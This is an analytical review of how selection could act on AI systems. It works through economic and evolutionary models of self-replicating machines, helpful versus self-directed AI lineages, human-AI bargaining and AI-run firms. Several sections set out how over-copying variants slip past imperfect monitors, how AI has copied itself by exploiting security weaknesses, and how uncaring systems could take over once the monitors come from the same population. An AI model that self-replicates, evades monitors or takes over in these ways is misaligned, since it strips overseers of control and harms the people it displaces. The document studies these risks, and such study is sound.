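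Boudry thinks such a release is likely at some point. He expects it to lead to a contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has continued for decades without a catastrophe. Müller and colleagues point to experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting or by exploiting security weaknesses. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce this ability, but they think it could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin.

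Despite these disagreements, Boudry supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating AI agents. Müller and colleagues also want complete, centralised human control over AI reproduction. This would be hard to achieve for models already downloaded.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest assessing whether an AI system can evolve. Regulators would check whether it can start new copies of itself, pass on its memory or instructions, and change what it passes on. They would also check whether any pressures favour some versions over others, and whether the system can access outside resources such as cloud computing. Developers of high-impact agents would have to keep records of each system's lineage.

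These conditions can be partly met. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system, repeatedly uses a language model to rewrite software agents and then tests the new versions. Müller and colleagues see it as a step towards an ecosystem, while Boudry considers it breeding because people chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents have successors.

### People and AI as one unit

Selection could also act on people and AI together. In 2025 the biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg suggested that the two might eventually form a single evolutionary individual, much as two ancient microbes merged into the first complex cell. People could provide energy and reproduction while AI handled information, according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025). Rainey and Hochberg see early signs in people's reliance on AI for memory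 and decisions, and in AI's influence on careers and choice of partners. Hochberg does not think such a merger would necessarily be threatening.

Dependence alone would not make people and AI a new individual. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, explains that combinations of the two would also need to have offspring that resemble them. A society could arrange this by giving every child an AI system derived from the ones its parents used. But a human generation lasts 25 to 30 years, so selection among such families would probably take centuries to have much effect.

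Firms could change faster. They already differ and compete, but they do not usually reproduce. If a firm's AI software contained its routines, knowledge and training methods, its owners could copy the software to a new site and recruit staff there, and the new firm would resemble the old one. Competition would then favour the firms that reproduced most reliably. Rainey expects that such firms would select, train and keep people based on how well they complied with the software's decisions.

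Rainey also warns that creating AI might not put people in charge of the combination. One of the two ancient microbes gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the cell. The other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. People could likewise remain essential but have little control. The comparison shows that this outcome is possible, but not how likely it is.

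### An economy in which machines build machines

In a market economy, firms can select machines by choosing the most profitable ones. In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, the economists Ely and Szentes (2024) asked whether this would be enough to stop machines from multiplying in ways that leave people worse off. Their model has three goods: hardware, electricity and consumption goods. People own the firms and all of the electricity, which is in fixed supply.

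Each firm buys one machine, which is a unit of hardware with software already on it, and decides how much electricity to give it. The software first uses the machine's output to make up to h copies of the machine, including the software, and then uses any remaining output for consumption goods. Production uses up the original machine, so the economy needs an average of one copy per machine to keep going.

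Ely and Szentes do not specify how much a machine produces. As an example, let a machine with e units of electricity produce 4e/(e + 1) units of output, which it can turn into either hardware or consumption goods. The total supply of electricity is 100 units.

| Machines | Electricity per machine | Total output | Output needed to replace machines | Output left for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.00 | 133 | 50 | 83 |
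| 100 | 1.00 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 200 | 0.50 | 267 | 200 | 67 |
| 300 | 0.33 | 300 | 300 | 0 |

People do best with 100 machines that each have an h of 1. Each machine replaces itself and makes one unit of consumption goods. A unit of electricity also costs one unit of consumption goods, so firms break even, and the owners of the electricity can buy everything the machines make for people. Adding more machines raises total output but leaves less for people, until at 300 machines the economy produces the most it can sustain and people consume nothing.

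Ely and Szentes then test whether each outcome is evolutionarily stable. They suppose that a copying error gives a different h to a few machines, too few to affect prices. Standard machines replace themselves one for one, so the outcome is unstable if any variant multiplies faster.

If buyers can see how many copies each machine makes of itself (h), the outcome that is best for people can be stable. Suppose buyers pay nothing for machines that make more than one copy. A firm that runs a machine with an h of 1.5 would get half a unit of consumption goods and 1.5 worthless copies, and would pay one unit for electricity. Because it would lose half a unit, the firm would leave the machine unplugged, and the variant would die out.

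This result holds only if buyers use the information. If they paid one unit for every machine regardless of its h, the same firm would break even and have no reason to unplug the machine, so the variant would spread.

If buyers cannot tell the machines apart, all machines have the same price and receive the same amount of electricity. A variant with an h of 1.5 then multiplies by 1.5 in each generation and grows from one machine in a million to one in a hundred in about 23 generations. The best outcome for people is therefore unstable. The outcome with 300 machines is stable because each machine has only enough electricity to make one copy, whatever its software would do with more.

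In Korinek's model, people who owned all the land could live on the rent. Here, people own all the electricity and every firm, but they end up with nothing to consume. The machines make nothing that people want to buy, so the price of electricity falls to zero.

### Why better monitoring only slows the spread

Ely and Szentes consider a third case, in which buyers see an imperfect reading, before buying a machine, of how many copies its parent made. The reading has a random error of up to *a* in either direction, so when every machine is supposed to make one copy, any reading between 1 − *a* and 1 + *a* looks normal. Ely and Szentes prove that, however small *a* is, the only stable outcome is still the one in which people consume nothing.

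To prove this, they make the conditions as hard as possible for the variant. They assume that whenever a reading is above 1 + a, all the copies it refers to are lost. A variant with an h above 1 then multiplies in each generation by at least:

h × G(1 + a − h)

Here G(x) is the probability that the error is at most x. Suppose the error never exceeds 0.1 and follows a triangular distribution, so that small errors are the most common and larger ones are steadily rarer. A machine that makes 1.01 copies gives a reading above 1.1 only if the error is greater than 0.09. This happens 0.5% of the time, so the variant multiplies by at least 1.01 × 0.995, or about 1.005.

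| Copies per machine | Chance of detection | Guaranteed growth per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.001 | 0.005% | × 1.001 |
| 1.01 | 0.5% | × 1.005 |
| 1.02 | 2% | × 0.9996 |
| 1.05 | 12.5% | × 0.92 |
| 1.10 | 50% | × 0.55 |

A variant's advantage is proportional to the number of extra copies it makes, while its risk of detection is proportional to the square of that number. A variant that makes half as many extra copies therefore has half the advantage but only a quarter of the risk. For a small enough deviation, the advantage is always greater than the risk, so small deviations can spread even if large ones fail.

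More precise monitoring slows the spread. Reducing the largest error tenfold, from 0.1 to 0.01, reduces the best guaranteed advantage about a hundredfold, from about 0.5% per generation to about 0.005%. The most successful variant would then take at most about 184,000 generations to grow from one machine in a million to one in a hundred, compared with at most about 1,900 with the larger error.

How much this matters in practice depends on how long a generation lasts. If each generation of hardware lasts three years, even 1,900 generations would take more than 5,000 years. If a generation lasts one day, the two limits are about 5 and 500 years. Software can copy itself within a day, but in this model each copy also needs a new machine.

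### What the result assumes

The proof requires errors to become very rare near the limit. If every error between −0.1 and 0.1 were equally likely, a machine that makes 1.01 copies would have a 5% chance of detection. Its guaranteed growth would be 1.01 × 0.95, or about 0.96, so the proof would no longer show that the variant spreads. If buyers scrapped every machine with an abnormal reading, the variant would die out.

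The assumption that larger measurement errors are rarer is reasonable, since real errors often follow this pattern. The assumption about how buyers interpret readings is less convincing. Buyers expect every machine to be standard, so they treat a reading of 1.09 exactly like a reading of 1.00. In practice, a buyer might be suspicious of a seller whose machines repeatedly gave high readings.

Combining readings would make small deviations easier to detect. With triangular errors of up to 0.1, the average of 400 readings has a standard error of about 0.002, so the average for a lineage that made 1.01 copies per machine would be about five standard errors too high. The records that Rana and Singh propose could help a regulator decide which readings to combine. But detecting a deviation of 0.0001 with the same confidence would take about four million readings, so this method also only delays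 the spread of the smallest deviations.

Ely and Szentes also assume that machines pass their software on unchanged and that people cannot replace it. Today, a company can erase a computer and install software from a master copy. In the example with triangular errors of up to 0.1, no variant could grow by more than about 0.5% per generation if buyers scrapped every machine with an abnormal reading. Reinstalling trusted software on a random 1% of machines in each generation would then eliminate every variant. This would work only if people could keep the master copy secure and check that the installation had succeeded.

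People in the model also cannot write new software. In the outcome with 300 machines, electricity is free, so a firm that could build a machine with an h of 1 would make a profit immediately. Existing firms earn nothing whether or not they run their machines, and hungry owners would probably unplug them. Ely and Szentes prove which outcomes are stable but do not model how the economy would move from one to another. Their argument that small deviations can spread is therefore more convincing than their prediction that human consumption would fall to zero.

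The nearest existing parallel that Ely and Szentes mention is the use of AI to train AI. Excessive copying would be harder to recognise there than in their model, because the real AI population is growing. In the model, a machine should make exactly one copy. If investors want 10% more machines in each generation, the right number is 1.10, and a machine that makes 1.11 copies might look like a slightly better investment.

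## Whether dependence on people keeps AI useful to them

In Ely and Szentes's model, selection favours machines that make more machines and nothing for people. Lo and Zhao found that AI's dependence on people, which Butler had relied on, is not enough alone to prevent this. An AI lineage that helps keep engineers healthy and power stations running benefits every lineage that needs engineers and power, including rivals that contributed nothing. Selection favours helping people only if they give more support to AI that helps them than to AI that doesn't.

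### Why one bad generation matters so much

Populations grow by multiplication, so one very bad period can undo several good ones. Suppose a population either doubles or shrinks to a quarter of its size each year, with equal chances. A good year and a bad year together multiply the population by 2 × 0.25 = 0.5, so it halves about every two years, even though the average of the two factors is 1.125, which suggests growth of 12.5% a year. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the long-run growth rate is the average logarithm of the yearly factors, which here is negative.

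Brennan and Lo (2012), in *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence*, gave an example of animals that nest either in a valley or on a plateau. In 75% of generations the weather is sunny, and only nests in the valley produce young. In the rest it rains, the valley floods, and only nests on the plateau produce young. An animal that always nests in the valley gives its own young the best odds. In their simulation, a group in which every animal did this grew from 10 to almost 16 million in 13 generations, and then the first rain wiped it out. A group in which each animal chose the valley with 75% probability numbered 174 million after 25 generations, far more than any other group.

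The result depends on the animals sharing the same weather. If each nest had its own weather, some valley nests would always succeed, and animals that always chose the valley would multiply fastest. Copies of an AI model resemble animals that share the same weather, because they share weights, suppliers and often data centres.

Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, apply the same reasoning to AI agents that must either finish a task or obey a rule. Suppose doing the task is rewarded in 80% of generations, obeying the rule is rewarded in the other 20%, and only rewarded copies leave successors. The lineage grows fastest if 80% of its copies do the task and the rest obey the rule, although each copy then has only a 68% chance of a reward, rather than the 80% it would have by always doing the task.

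### Helping people as insurance

Lo and Zhao count AI systems in instances, each a fixed amount of computing power. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, lasting three months to a year. In each generation, an instance is either self-directed or helpful. A self-directed instance puts everything it earns into making more instances. A helpful one gives up a share of its earnings, c, to provide a service to people, such as public health work or infrastructure upkeep. Neither kind needs to have intentions towards people.

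Each generation also has a probability p of a failure that hits the whole lineage at once, such as a fault in the shared weights, a loss of power or a coordinated shutdown. People then repair some of the instances. They repair a helpful instance with probability s, the *targeting accuracy*, and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s, so s = 0.5 means they choose at random.

Suppose p is 0.02, c is 0.10, people target perfectly, and AI cannot repair itself. A self-directed instance leaves 1.5 instances in a normal generation, and a repaired instance leaves one after a failure.

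| Share of instances that help | Growth factor in a normal generation | Growth factor after a failure | Long-run growth factor per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.50 | 0 | Dies out at the first failure |
| 5% | 1.49 | 0.05 | 1.394 |
| 20% | 1.47 | 0.20 | 1.413 |
| 50% | 1.43 | 0.50 | 1.395 |
| 100% | 1.35 | 1.00 | 1.342 |

Helping slows the lineage's growth a little in normal generations but saves part of the lineage after a failure. If it helps too little, it loses nearly everything when a failure comes, but helping too much makes it grow slowly the rest of the time.

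Failures in this example happen once every 50 generations on average, or every 12.5 years if a generation lasts three months. Until one does, the lineage that never helps grows fastest. An observer could watch selfish AI outgrow the rest for a decade and wrongly conclude that selection would always favour it.

### How much helping selection favours

If people offer only repair, and target it better than chance, the share of helpful behaviour that grows fastest is:

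f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/(2s − 1)

Here h_H is the amount of repair an instance gets from people when they choose to repair it, and h_A is the amount the lineage can provide for itself. If the formula gives a number below 0 or above 1, the share is 0 or 1, respectively.

Lo and Zhao call p/c the *hedge*, the value of helping as insurance. It rises when failures are more likely and falls when helping takes more resources. The second term is *leakage*, the loss of incentive to help because people mistakenly repair some selfish instances, which are protected without helping. The last term is *substitution*, the loss of incentive to help because the lineage can repair itself.

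| Targeting accuracy | Self-repair as a share of human repair | Hedge | Leakage | Substitution | Helpful share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 95% | 0% | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 95% | 10% | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| 95% | 20% | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0 |

AI stops helping people long before it can do without them. Even with perfect targeting, selection favours AI that doesn't help once self-repair reaches about 20.4% of human repair. Without any self-repair, helping still disappears if targeting accuracy falls below about 85.5%. People would therefore have to reliably distinguish AI that helps from AI that doesn't, even while it depended on them completely.

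People can also reward helpful AI before anything fails, which has a much larger effect. With 95% accuracy and no self-repair, a reward worth 5% of an instance's normal earnings raises the helpful share from 15% to 31%. A reward of about 9% makes every instance helpful. Ordinary payment may therefore do more than the promise of rescue to keep AI useful. But customers mostly pay for what benefits them, so the hospital in the earlier example had no reason to pay its software supplier to keep other people's electricity cheap.

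The formula assumes that instances of a lineage act independently, as separate copies with different users might. If they all act alike, the lineage cannot protect itself by having a fifth of them help, and selection favours either all of them helping or none. In the running example, people would then need a targeting accuracy of at least 99.4% to make AI helpful, even if it could not repair itself at all. The independence assumption is a serious limitation because copies with the same weights may well make the same choices, and some AI systems already work in large coordinated groups.

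### Doing without human repair

A lineage can spend part of its earnings on its own repair capacity, such as backup copies, spare chips or robots that maintain data centres. Selection then favours either self-repair or helping people, whichever buys more repair per unit of earnings. With a cost of helping of 0.10 and 95% targeting accuracy, each unit of earnings spent on helping buys nine units of extra repair from people. Selection therefore favours helping if a unit spent on self-repair buys eight, but if better technology raises that to ten, selection favours self-repair and helping disappears. The lineage spends about 1.5% of its earnings on protection just before and just after the switch, but people receive none of it afterwards.

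The switch is abrupt because the two kinds of protection serve the same purpose. A gradual improvement in robots could therefore have no visible effect on AI's behaviour for years and then change it completely.

AI can also outgrow human help without any new technology. Suppose people can provide only a fixed total amount of repair, and that self-repair is at first 1% of what people provide per instance. With 95% accuracy, the helpful share is about 13%. If the AI population grows tenfold, the human repair available per instance falls to a tenth, and the helpful share falls to 4%. The share reaches zero when the population is a little over 13 times its original size. An AI population growing by 30% a year would reach that size in ten years.

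If AI can keep growing without people, this loss of helping is permanent. If it can't, failures limit the size of its population, and helping may or may not return. Lo and Zhao simulated one such case, in which helping disappeared during long runs of good luck and came back after failures. The dilution argument works better for repairs that need replacement chips or engineers' time, which have to be divided among the instances that need them, than for software repairs, where one patch can fix all of them.

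### Evaluation as a public good

To target repair, someone has to find out which AI systems help people. Evaluation is costly, and much of its benefit goes to people who didn't pay for it. Suppose 1,000 firms use AI, and each would have to spend £10,000 a year to evaluate its systems properly. Each firm's evaluation improves AI enough to be worth £50 to every firm. The total benefit is £50,000, five times the cost, but the firm that pays gets only £50 of it, so every firm does better by leaving evaluation to the others.

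In Lo and Zhao's model, some people evaluate AI carefully and the rest support it at random. If the benefits reach everyone equally, the careful people bear an extra burden, have fewer descendants and eventually disappear. If they keep some of the benefit for themselves, careful evaluation can survive, but only if enough people already practise it. In the running example, with no self-repair and careful evaluators who are right 95% of the time, at least 79% of people must evaluate carefully before selection favours any helping. The first few people to do so would bear the burden without changing the outcome.

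Current evaluation of advanced AI has some of the features of an underfunded public good. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the documents that developers publish about their models. Developers had carried out 68% of these evaluations internally. The same few outside evaluators appeared repeatedly, funded by a small set of donors, companies and governments, and in some cases by the developers whose models they helped evaluate. Developers have their own reasons to test their products, so there is more evaluation than in the public-goods model's worst case, but those reasons do not necessarily extend to harms that fall on outsiders.

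Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, describe evaluation as shared measurement infrastructure that users, investors and regulators rely on. They warn of conflicts of interest when evaluators take money from developers. More testing also does not always help people choose better. In their simulated market, keeping test questions and scoring weights secret made most scores match users' satisfaction more closely, but a few matched it less closely. They treat this result as a hypothesis to test on real markets.

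The usual way to fund a public good is to make everyone contribute. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic funding "unpredictable and insufficient" and proposes a pooled fund. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) recommends public institutes like those that maintain measurement standards, with legal protection from the companies they assess. In Illinois, the law SB 315 requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026).

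The Illinois rule prevents large developers from leaving the cost to one another. But each developer hires its own auditors, who check whether it has complied with the law, a narrower question than whether its AI benefits people. Most outside evaluators have also had no access to developers' live internal systems. Penalties, like rewards, need accurate measurement, because penalties based on poor measurement can favour AI that only appears to comply.

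### How much helping people need

Even if selection favours some helping, it may not be enough for people to survive. Lo and Zhao assume that the human population grows at this rate:

human growth = growth without AI + exposure × (f × benefit − (1 − f) × harm)

Exposure measures AI's influence on people and rises as AI becomes more abundant relative to them. Benefit is the effect of helpful AI activity, and harm is the effect of self-directed activity. If exposure can rise without limit, people survive in the long run only if the helpful share is greater than:

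harm/(benefit + harm)

If 20% of AI instances are helpful and the rest are selfish, a helpful instance must do more than four times as much good as a selfish one does harm for people to benefit overall. The required ratio rises to about six when the helpful share is 15%, and to about 24 when it is 4%. If a helpful instance does only twice as much good as a selfish one does harm, the helpful share must exceed 33%. Below that share, some AI instances could go on helping people indefinitely while the human population declined to zero.

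The share of AI instances that must be helpful is lower if AI's influence has a ceiling, because people's own growth can then make up for part of the harm. If a helpful instance does twice as much good as a selfish one does harm, the required share is 33% before counting that growth. It falls to 17% if the growth could offset half the harm that entirely selfish AI would do at the ceiling.

These conditions apply to AI that can outgrow the human population without human repair. If people's ability to repair AI also rises with their numbers, the result can depend on luck. A larger human population can offer more repair, which makes AI more helpful and so lets the human population grow further. A decline can reinforce itself in the same way. Meanwhile, the AI population is growing, so its behaviour matters more to people each year.

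Lo and Zhao simulated this race with a 10% chance of failure in each AI generation, a 20% cost of helping and 98% targeting accuracy. People needed more than 32% of AI to be helpful. To achieve this, they had to increase their repair capacity until AI's own capacity was at most about 17% as large, and do so before AI became abundant enough to make the human population fall. They succeeded within ten human generations in 52% of 1,000 runs with identical starting conditions.

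The runs differed only in when failures occurred. In one run that people won, five failures struck AI during the first human generation, which gave people time, and the helpful share passed 32% in the fourth generation. In a run that people lost, only one failure came early, and AI grew too quickly.

However, the equation for human growth includes no direct harm from these failures. If AI ran hospitals and food distribution, five breakdowns in 25 years might kill many people. A society that depended heavily on AI might therefore gain much less from early failures than the simulated society does.

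### The protection that full dependence gives

If AI cannot repair itself at all, it cannot drive the human population to zero. As the human population shrinks, people can repair less, so each failure destroys more of the AI population. AI's influence then weakens and people can recover. In another of Lo and Zhao's simulations, the helpful share stayed at 20%, below the 32% that people needed. The human population fell, then AI collapsed, people recovered, and AI began to grow again.

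This protects people from extinction but not from repeated declines. It also assumes that they can still manage without AI. In a separate calculation, Lo and Zhao treat independent human skills as insurance against AI failures. Suppose that keeping these skills reduces people's reproduction by 30% in normal times, and that each AI generation has a 0.2% chance of a failure in which only independent people can reproduce. With 50 AI generations to one human generation, selection would favour independence in only about 32% of cases. People would become less prepared for AI's collapse as AI became more reliable.

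AI's dependence on people may also leave them alive but poorer. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) models people and AI as two parties bargaining over resources. An AI system with no concern for people would give them at most the fraction of its output that it would lose without them. In Mohseni's equations, if AI makes resources in human hands five times as productive, people need 20% of all resources to be as well off as they were before AI. They can get that share through exchange only while AI would lose more than 20% of its output without them.

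Even if a powerful AI system depended entirely on people, it might pay them only enough to keep them working. They would have to accept if refusing would leave them even worse off. This could happen without violence if AI had already outbid them for land and energy.

Mohseni also finds that dependence benefits only the suppliers AI cannot replace. If AI needs electricity that either of two towns could provide, it can play them against each other until both accept the lowest price they can bear. If it needs a part that only one company makes, that company can charge a good price, but this does little for anyone else unless the company shares the money. AI could therefore depend wholly on people while most of them had no influence over it.

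The mitochondria in Rainey's comparison seem to be a counterexample, because they have lasted despite their weak position. Mohseni replies that cells generally keep mitochondria because they still need them. The microbe *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to do an essential job. A partner can also persist under the other's control, as domesticated animals do, but that is hardly the mutual dependence people hope for.

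Mohseni argues that once AI no longer needs people, they can stay as well off as before only if it cares about their welfare or they can still penalize it heavily. Competition among AI systems could eliminate those that care, because a system that leaves resources for people has fewer to multiply with. If caring systems leave people 20% of their resources, and monitors catch half of the uncaring ones, the penalty must be at least 40% of an uncaring system's resources to stop such systems from spreading. If the monitors are themselves AI systems from the same population, enforcement weakens as uncaring systems spread. With a penalty of 80% and the same initial detection rate, uncaring systems take over once they make up more than half of the population.

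Mohseni concedes that an AI system with limited goals might have no use for what people own and could leave people alone. Growth might also mean that supporting people takes only a very small share of resources. Neither possibility requires AI to depend on people, so a good outcome remains possible after dependence ends. But that outcome would then rest on the goals of AI systems, which neither model can predict.

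### Unmeasured quantities and slow selection

Lo and Zhao assume the effect of AI on human growth instead of deriving it from a model of an economy. In Korinek's model, machines harm people by bidding up the price of land, and the result depends on who owns the land. Lo and Zhao's equations don't include ownership, so a selfish AI system does the same harm whether its profits go to a pension fund or into more computers. If self-directed AI did no harm, people would survive in their model without any help, so the prediction of human decline depends on this assumed effect.

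Population is also a poor measure of how people are doing, because AI could greatly improve their lives or make them poorer without changing how many people there are.

A different weakness of the free-riding account is that it treats careful evaluation as an inherited trait that spreads or disappears over human generations of 25 to 30 years. Governments can change who evaluates AI within a few years, as Illinois has done. The firms in the earlier example would still have an incentive to avoid the cost of evaluation, since that incentive does not depend on inheritance. This is a reason not to rely on volunteers, but it gives little reason to expect that evaluation must disappear.

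Selection among AI systems can be slow too. In the running example with perfect targeting, suppose a lineage with the best helpful share, 20%, starts out 1% as large as a rival with a share of 5%. It would need at least 360 generations on average to catch up, or 90 years at three months each. In Lo and Zhao's simulations of AI after people stop controlling its reproduction, it took a median of 600 to 2,200 AI generations to come close to the long-run result. Yet in their race between people and AI, they assume that AI adjusts at once.

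Helping can disappear faster when people stop favouring it entirely. If helping reduces an AI's reproduction by 5% and failures are rare, the size of an entirely helpful lineage relative to a selfish one falls to about 8% of its starting value within 50 AI generations. Good behaviour that people had enforced for years could therefore persist for a while after enforcement ended, misleading them into thinking it no longer needed support.

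AI systems could also adapt by learning, which would be much faster than selection alone. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) shows that natural selection can take arbitrarily long when the best behaviour is rare at first, whereas systems that learn and pass on what they have learned do not have to wait for that behaviour to spread by selection. This makes immediate adjustment more plausible. But such systems improve at whatever their evaluators measure, so if the measure is wrong, more searching leads them to the wrong behaviour sooner.

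Nobody has estimated the model's parameters from data. Lo and Zhao instead drew 400,000 combinations from ranges they considered illustrative, with no self-repair and no rewards in normal times. In 2.4% of the combinations, the helpful share was high enough for humans to survive. A reward worth 20% of normal earnings raised this to 36.4%, while more favourable ranges for failures, costs, targeting and the required share together raised it to 99.7%. These percentages depend on the chosen ranges and are not probabilities of survival. The chance of a failure that destroys every instance people don't repair is especially uncertain, because there is no record of such failures.

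## How AI-run organisations displace human ones

Lo and Zhao's model contains people and AI systems but no firms, hospitals or professions. Sociologists in the field of organisational ecology have studied how one kind of organisation replaces another since the 1970s. Their theories can also apply to AI-run organisations, in which AI does most of the work and makes the routine decisions. People may still own these organisations and keep the profits.

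### Why old organisations rarely become new ones

In *The Population Ecology of Organizations* (1977), Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued that organisations are slow to change, so a population of them changes mainly because some close and different ones open. According to Singh and Lumsden's *Theory and Research in Organizational Ecology* (1990), Hannan and Freeman later argued that organisations are slow to change because modern societies favour those that perform reliably and can account for what they do. This requires stable routines, which are hard to alter.

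Suppose 8% of a country's accountancy firms close each year and AI-run firms replace every one that closes. Human-run firms fall to half of the total in a little over eight years, although none of them has changed how it works. If only half of the replacements are AI-run, human-run firms still make up 72% of the total after ten years and never fall below half. The outcome therefore depends more on who founds new firms than on whether existing ones adapt.

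New organisations usually fail more often than old ones, which ecologists call the liability of newness. Their staff have to learn unfamiliar roles and how to work together, and customers already know the established competitors. AI would remove much of the staffing problem, because a founder could copy a team of agents that already works well elsewhere. New firms would still have to win over customers, so old human-run firms with loyal clients may last longer than the 8% figure implies. Singh and Lumsden note that age itself may explain only part of the pattern, since weak firms close early and the survivors are stronger.

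### From unfamiliar to crowded

Lenders, insurers and customers may hesitate to deal with a kind of organisation they have never dealt with before. Hannan argued in 1986 that each early entrant makes a new kind of organisation seem more legitimate, which encourages people to found more, until there are so many that competition discourages newcomers. Ecologists call this *density dependence*, and Singh and Lumsden considered the evidence for its effect on foundings strong.

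The table uses invented numbers to show how this might work for AI-run accountancy firms. If there are N firms, 5 + 0.4N − 0.001N² new ones open each year, and 10% of existing firms close.

| AI-run firms | Openings per year | Closures per year | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1 | +8 |
| 100 | 35 | 10 | +25 |
| 200 | 45 | 20 | +25 |
| 300 | 35 | 30 | +5 |
| 400 | 5 | 40 | −35 |

The population settles at about 316 firms. Someone who saw only the first ten might conclude that AI-run accountancy was a curiosity. Closures of human-run firms could speed up the process by freeing customers and premises, but very many closures would warn founders that the whole trade was in trouble.

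AI-run firms may not gain legitimacy just by becoming more numerous. One company could register a thousand of them in an afternoon, and customers would have no more reason to trust the last than the first. If they all ran copies of the same system, a scandal at one would also damage the rest.

### Small specialists beside a giant

Glenn Carroll's theory of *resource partitioning* (1985) explains how small organisations can multiply while large ones dominate. It applies to markets where large organisations have much lower costs. Generalists compete for the centre of the market, where most customers want similar things. When there are many generalists, competition pushes some to the edges, where they use their size to beat the specialists. Once a few large generalists hold the centre, specialists can thrive at the edges.

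Carroll and Anand Swaminathan tested the idea on American beer. Mass producers increasingly dominated the market, yet the number of breweries rose from 43 in 1983 to more than 1,400 by mid-2000, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2002). Almost all the newcomers were microbreweries. Carroll sees the same pattern in airlines, auditing, music recording and newspapers.

These figures count firms rather than barrels of beer. Human-run firms could likewise become more numerous while losing most of their business. For example, a town might have 1,000 accountancy clients, 800 who want a standard tax return and 200 with unusual affairs. Four human-run firms serve 250 clients each, the minimum each needs to survive. An AI-run firm then takes the 800 standard clients by charging much less. The remaining 200 are too few to support even one of the old firms, but they could support ten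 specialists who charge more and need only 20 clients each. The town would then have ten human-run firms instead of four, but together they would serve only a fifth of the clients.

The theory therefore predicts that mid-sized firms selling standard services will close first, and that small firms with unusual work will survive. Specialists can also survive brief disturbances, but Singh and Lumsden report that generalists do better when large changes last a long time. For example, a specialist might survive if its clients tried out a new AI model for six months, but not if they did so for ten years.

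This prediction depends on variety being expensive for large organisations. A brewery has to make a separate batch of each beer, but an AI service might tailor its work to each client at little extra cost. Human specialists would then need to offer something that software cannot copy. According to UC Davis' *Research Offers Caution for Craft Breweries*, an authentic identity with local customers was one key to success for small brewers, and Swaminathan advised caution about expanding. A law firm that sells its partners' personal attention would face a similar limit on growth, because it could not take on many more clients without giving each one less of that attention.

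### How large an AI-run firm could become

Economists think one big firm does not produce everything partly because people cannot pass on all they know, may avoid work, and become harder to coordinate as a firm grows. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, argue that these obstacles may not apply to AI. Agents can share information almost instantly, and developers can try to build agents that do not shirk. A firm can also train its agents on records of their own work and copy each improvement to all of them, so the largest firm may improve fastest.

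Such a firm might expand into other industries if what its agents learn in one is useful in another. Hadfield and Koh describe a model in which it gradually becomes cheaper to keep different abilities within one firm, until the economy suddenly switches from many specialised firms to a few large ones that operate across many industries. Carroll's specialists would then face a large firm that could enter their part of the market whenever it became profitable.

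AI could also make firms smaller by making it cheaper to buy work from outsiders. If a task costs £100 to organise within a firm and £120 to buy, the firm does it itself. If AI reduces these costs to £40 and £30, the firm buys it instead, perhaps from one person with a few agents. Which cost falls further would have to be measured, and may differ between industries.

Hadfield and Koh stress that developers cannot be sure what goals their agents are pursuing. The money a firm saves on supervising employees may therefore go to supervising software. Even if a few firms came to dominate, they would not necessarily gain power over prices or harm consumers.

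### Selection between firms and inside them

Competition between firms can favour different AI systems from competition inside them. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, separates the two with the Price equation, which biologists use to divide evolutionary change between levels:

w̄ × Δπ̄ = Cov(w_g, π_g) + E[Cov(w_i, π_i)]

Here w̄ is average growth and Δπ̄ is the change in the average of some trait, which Harré takes to be performance. The first term on the right measures whether firms with more of the trait grow faster. The second measures whether individuals with more of the trait multiply faster than others in the same firm.

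Suppose two firms each run 100 AI agents, only some of which check their work. Managers in both firms make more copies of the agents that skip the checks, because those agents finish sooner. But customers prefer the firm whose agents make fewer mistakes.

| | Careful firm | Hasty firm | Both firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that check, before | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 50.0% |
| Agents that check, after | 96 of 126 | 16 of 96 | 50.5% |

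Checking becomes rarer inside each firm but slightly more common overall, because the careful firm has grown. In the equation, competition between firms contributes +0.045 and competition inside them −0.040. But if each kind of agent in each firm kept multiplying at its current rate, the share of agents that check would fall below half by the fourth round.

Harré adds separate terms for people and for AI, and others for how the performance of one relates to the success of the other, such as when a manager's promotion depends on how well the software does. Because the equation only divides a change into parts, it cannot forecast which part will be larger. But it does suggest a drawback of the concentration that Hadfield and Koh describe. If only a few similar firms remain, customers can no longer reward a more careful one.

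### Who may handle a problem

Some human organisations have a legal right to do their work. In *The System of Professions* (1988), the sociologist Andrew Abbott argued that professions compete for *jurisdiction*, the recognised right to handle a kind of problem. They claim it in law, in public opinion and in the workplace, and they can keep it in one while losing it in another. A profession may settle for less than full control, for example by supervising another occupation that does most of the work.

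AI could take over most of a profession's work even if the profession keeps its legal rights. Suppose 1,000 structural engineers each design and sign ten buildings a year. If AI does the designs, each engineer can check and sign 100. Even if cheaper designs double the demand to 20,000 buildings, 200 engineers are enough. Licensing preserves the engineers' exclusive right to sign and the income of those who still do, but not the other 800 jobs. Clients can also bypass the profession. A tenant who asks a chatbot how to recover a deposit may never consult a lawyer, even where the law restricts who may appear in court.

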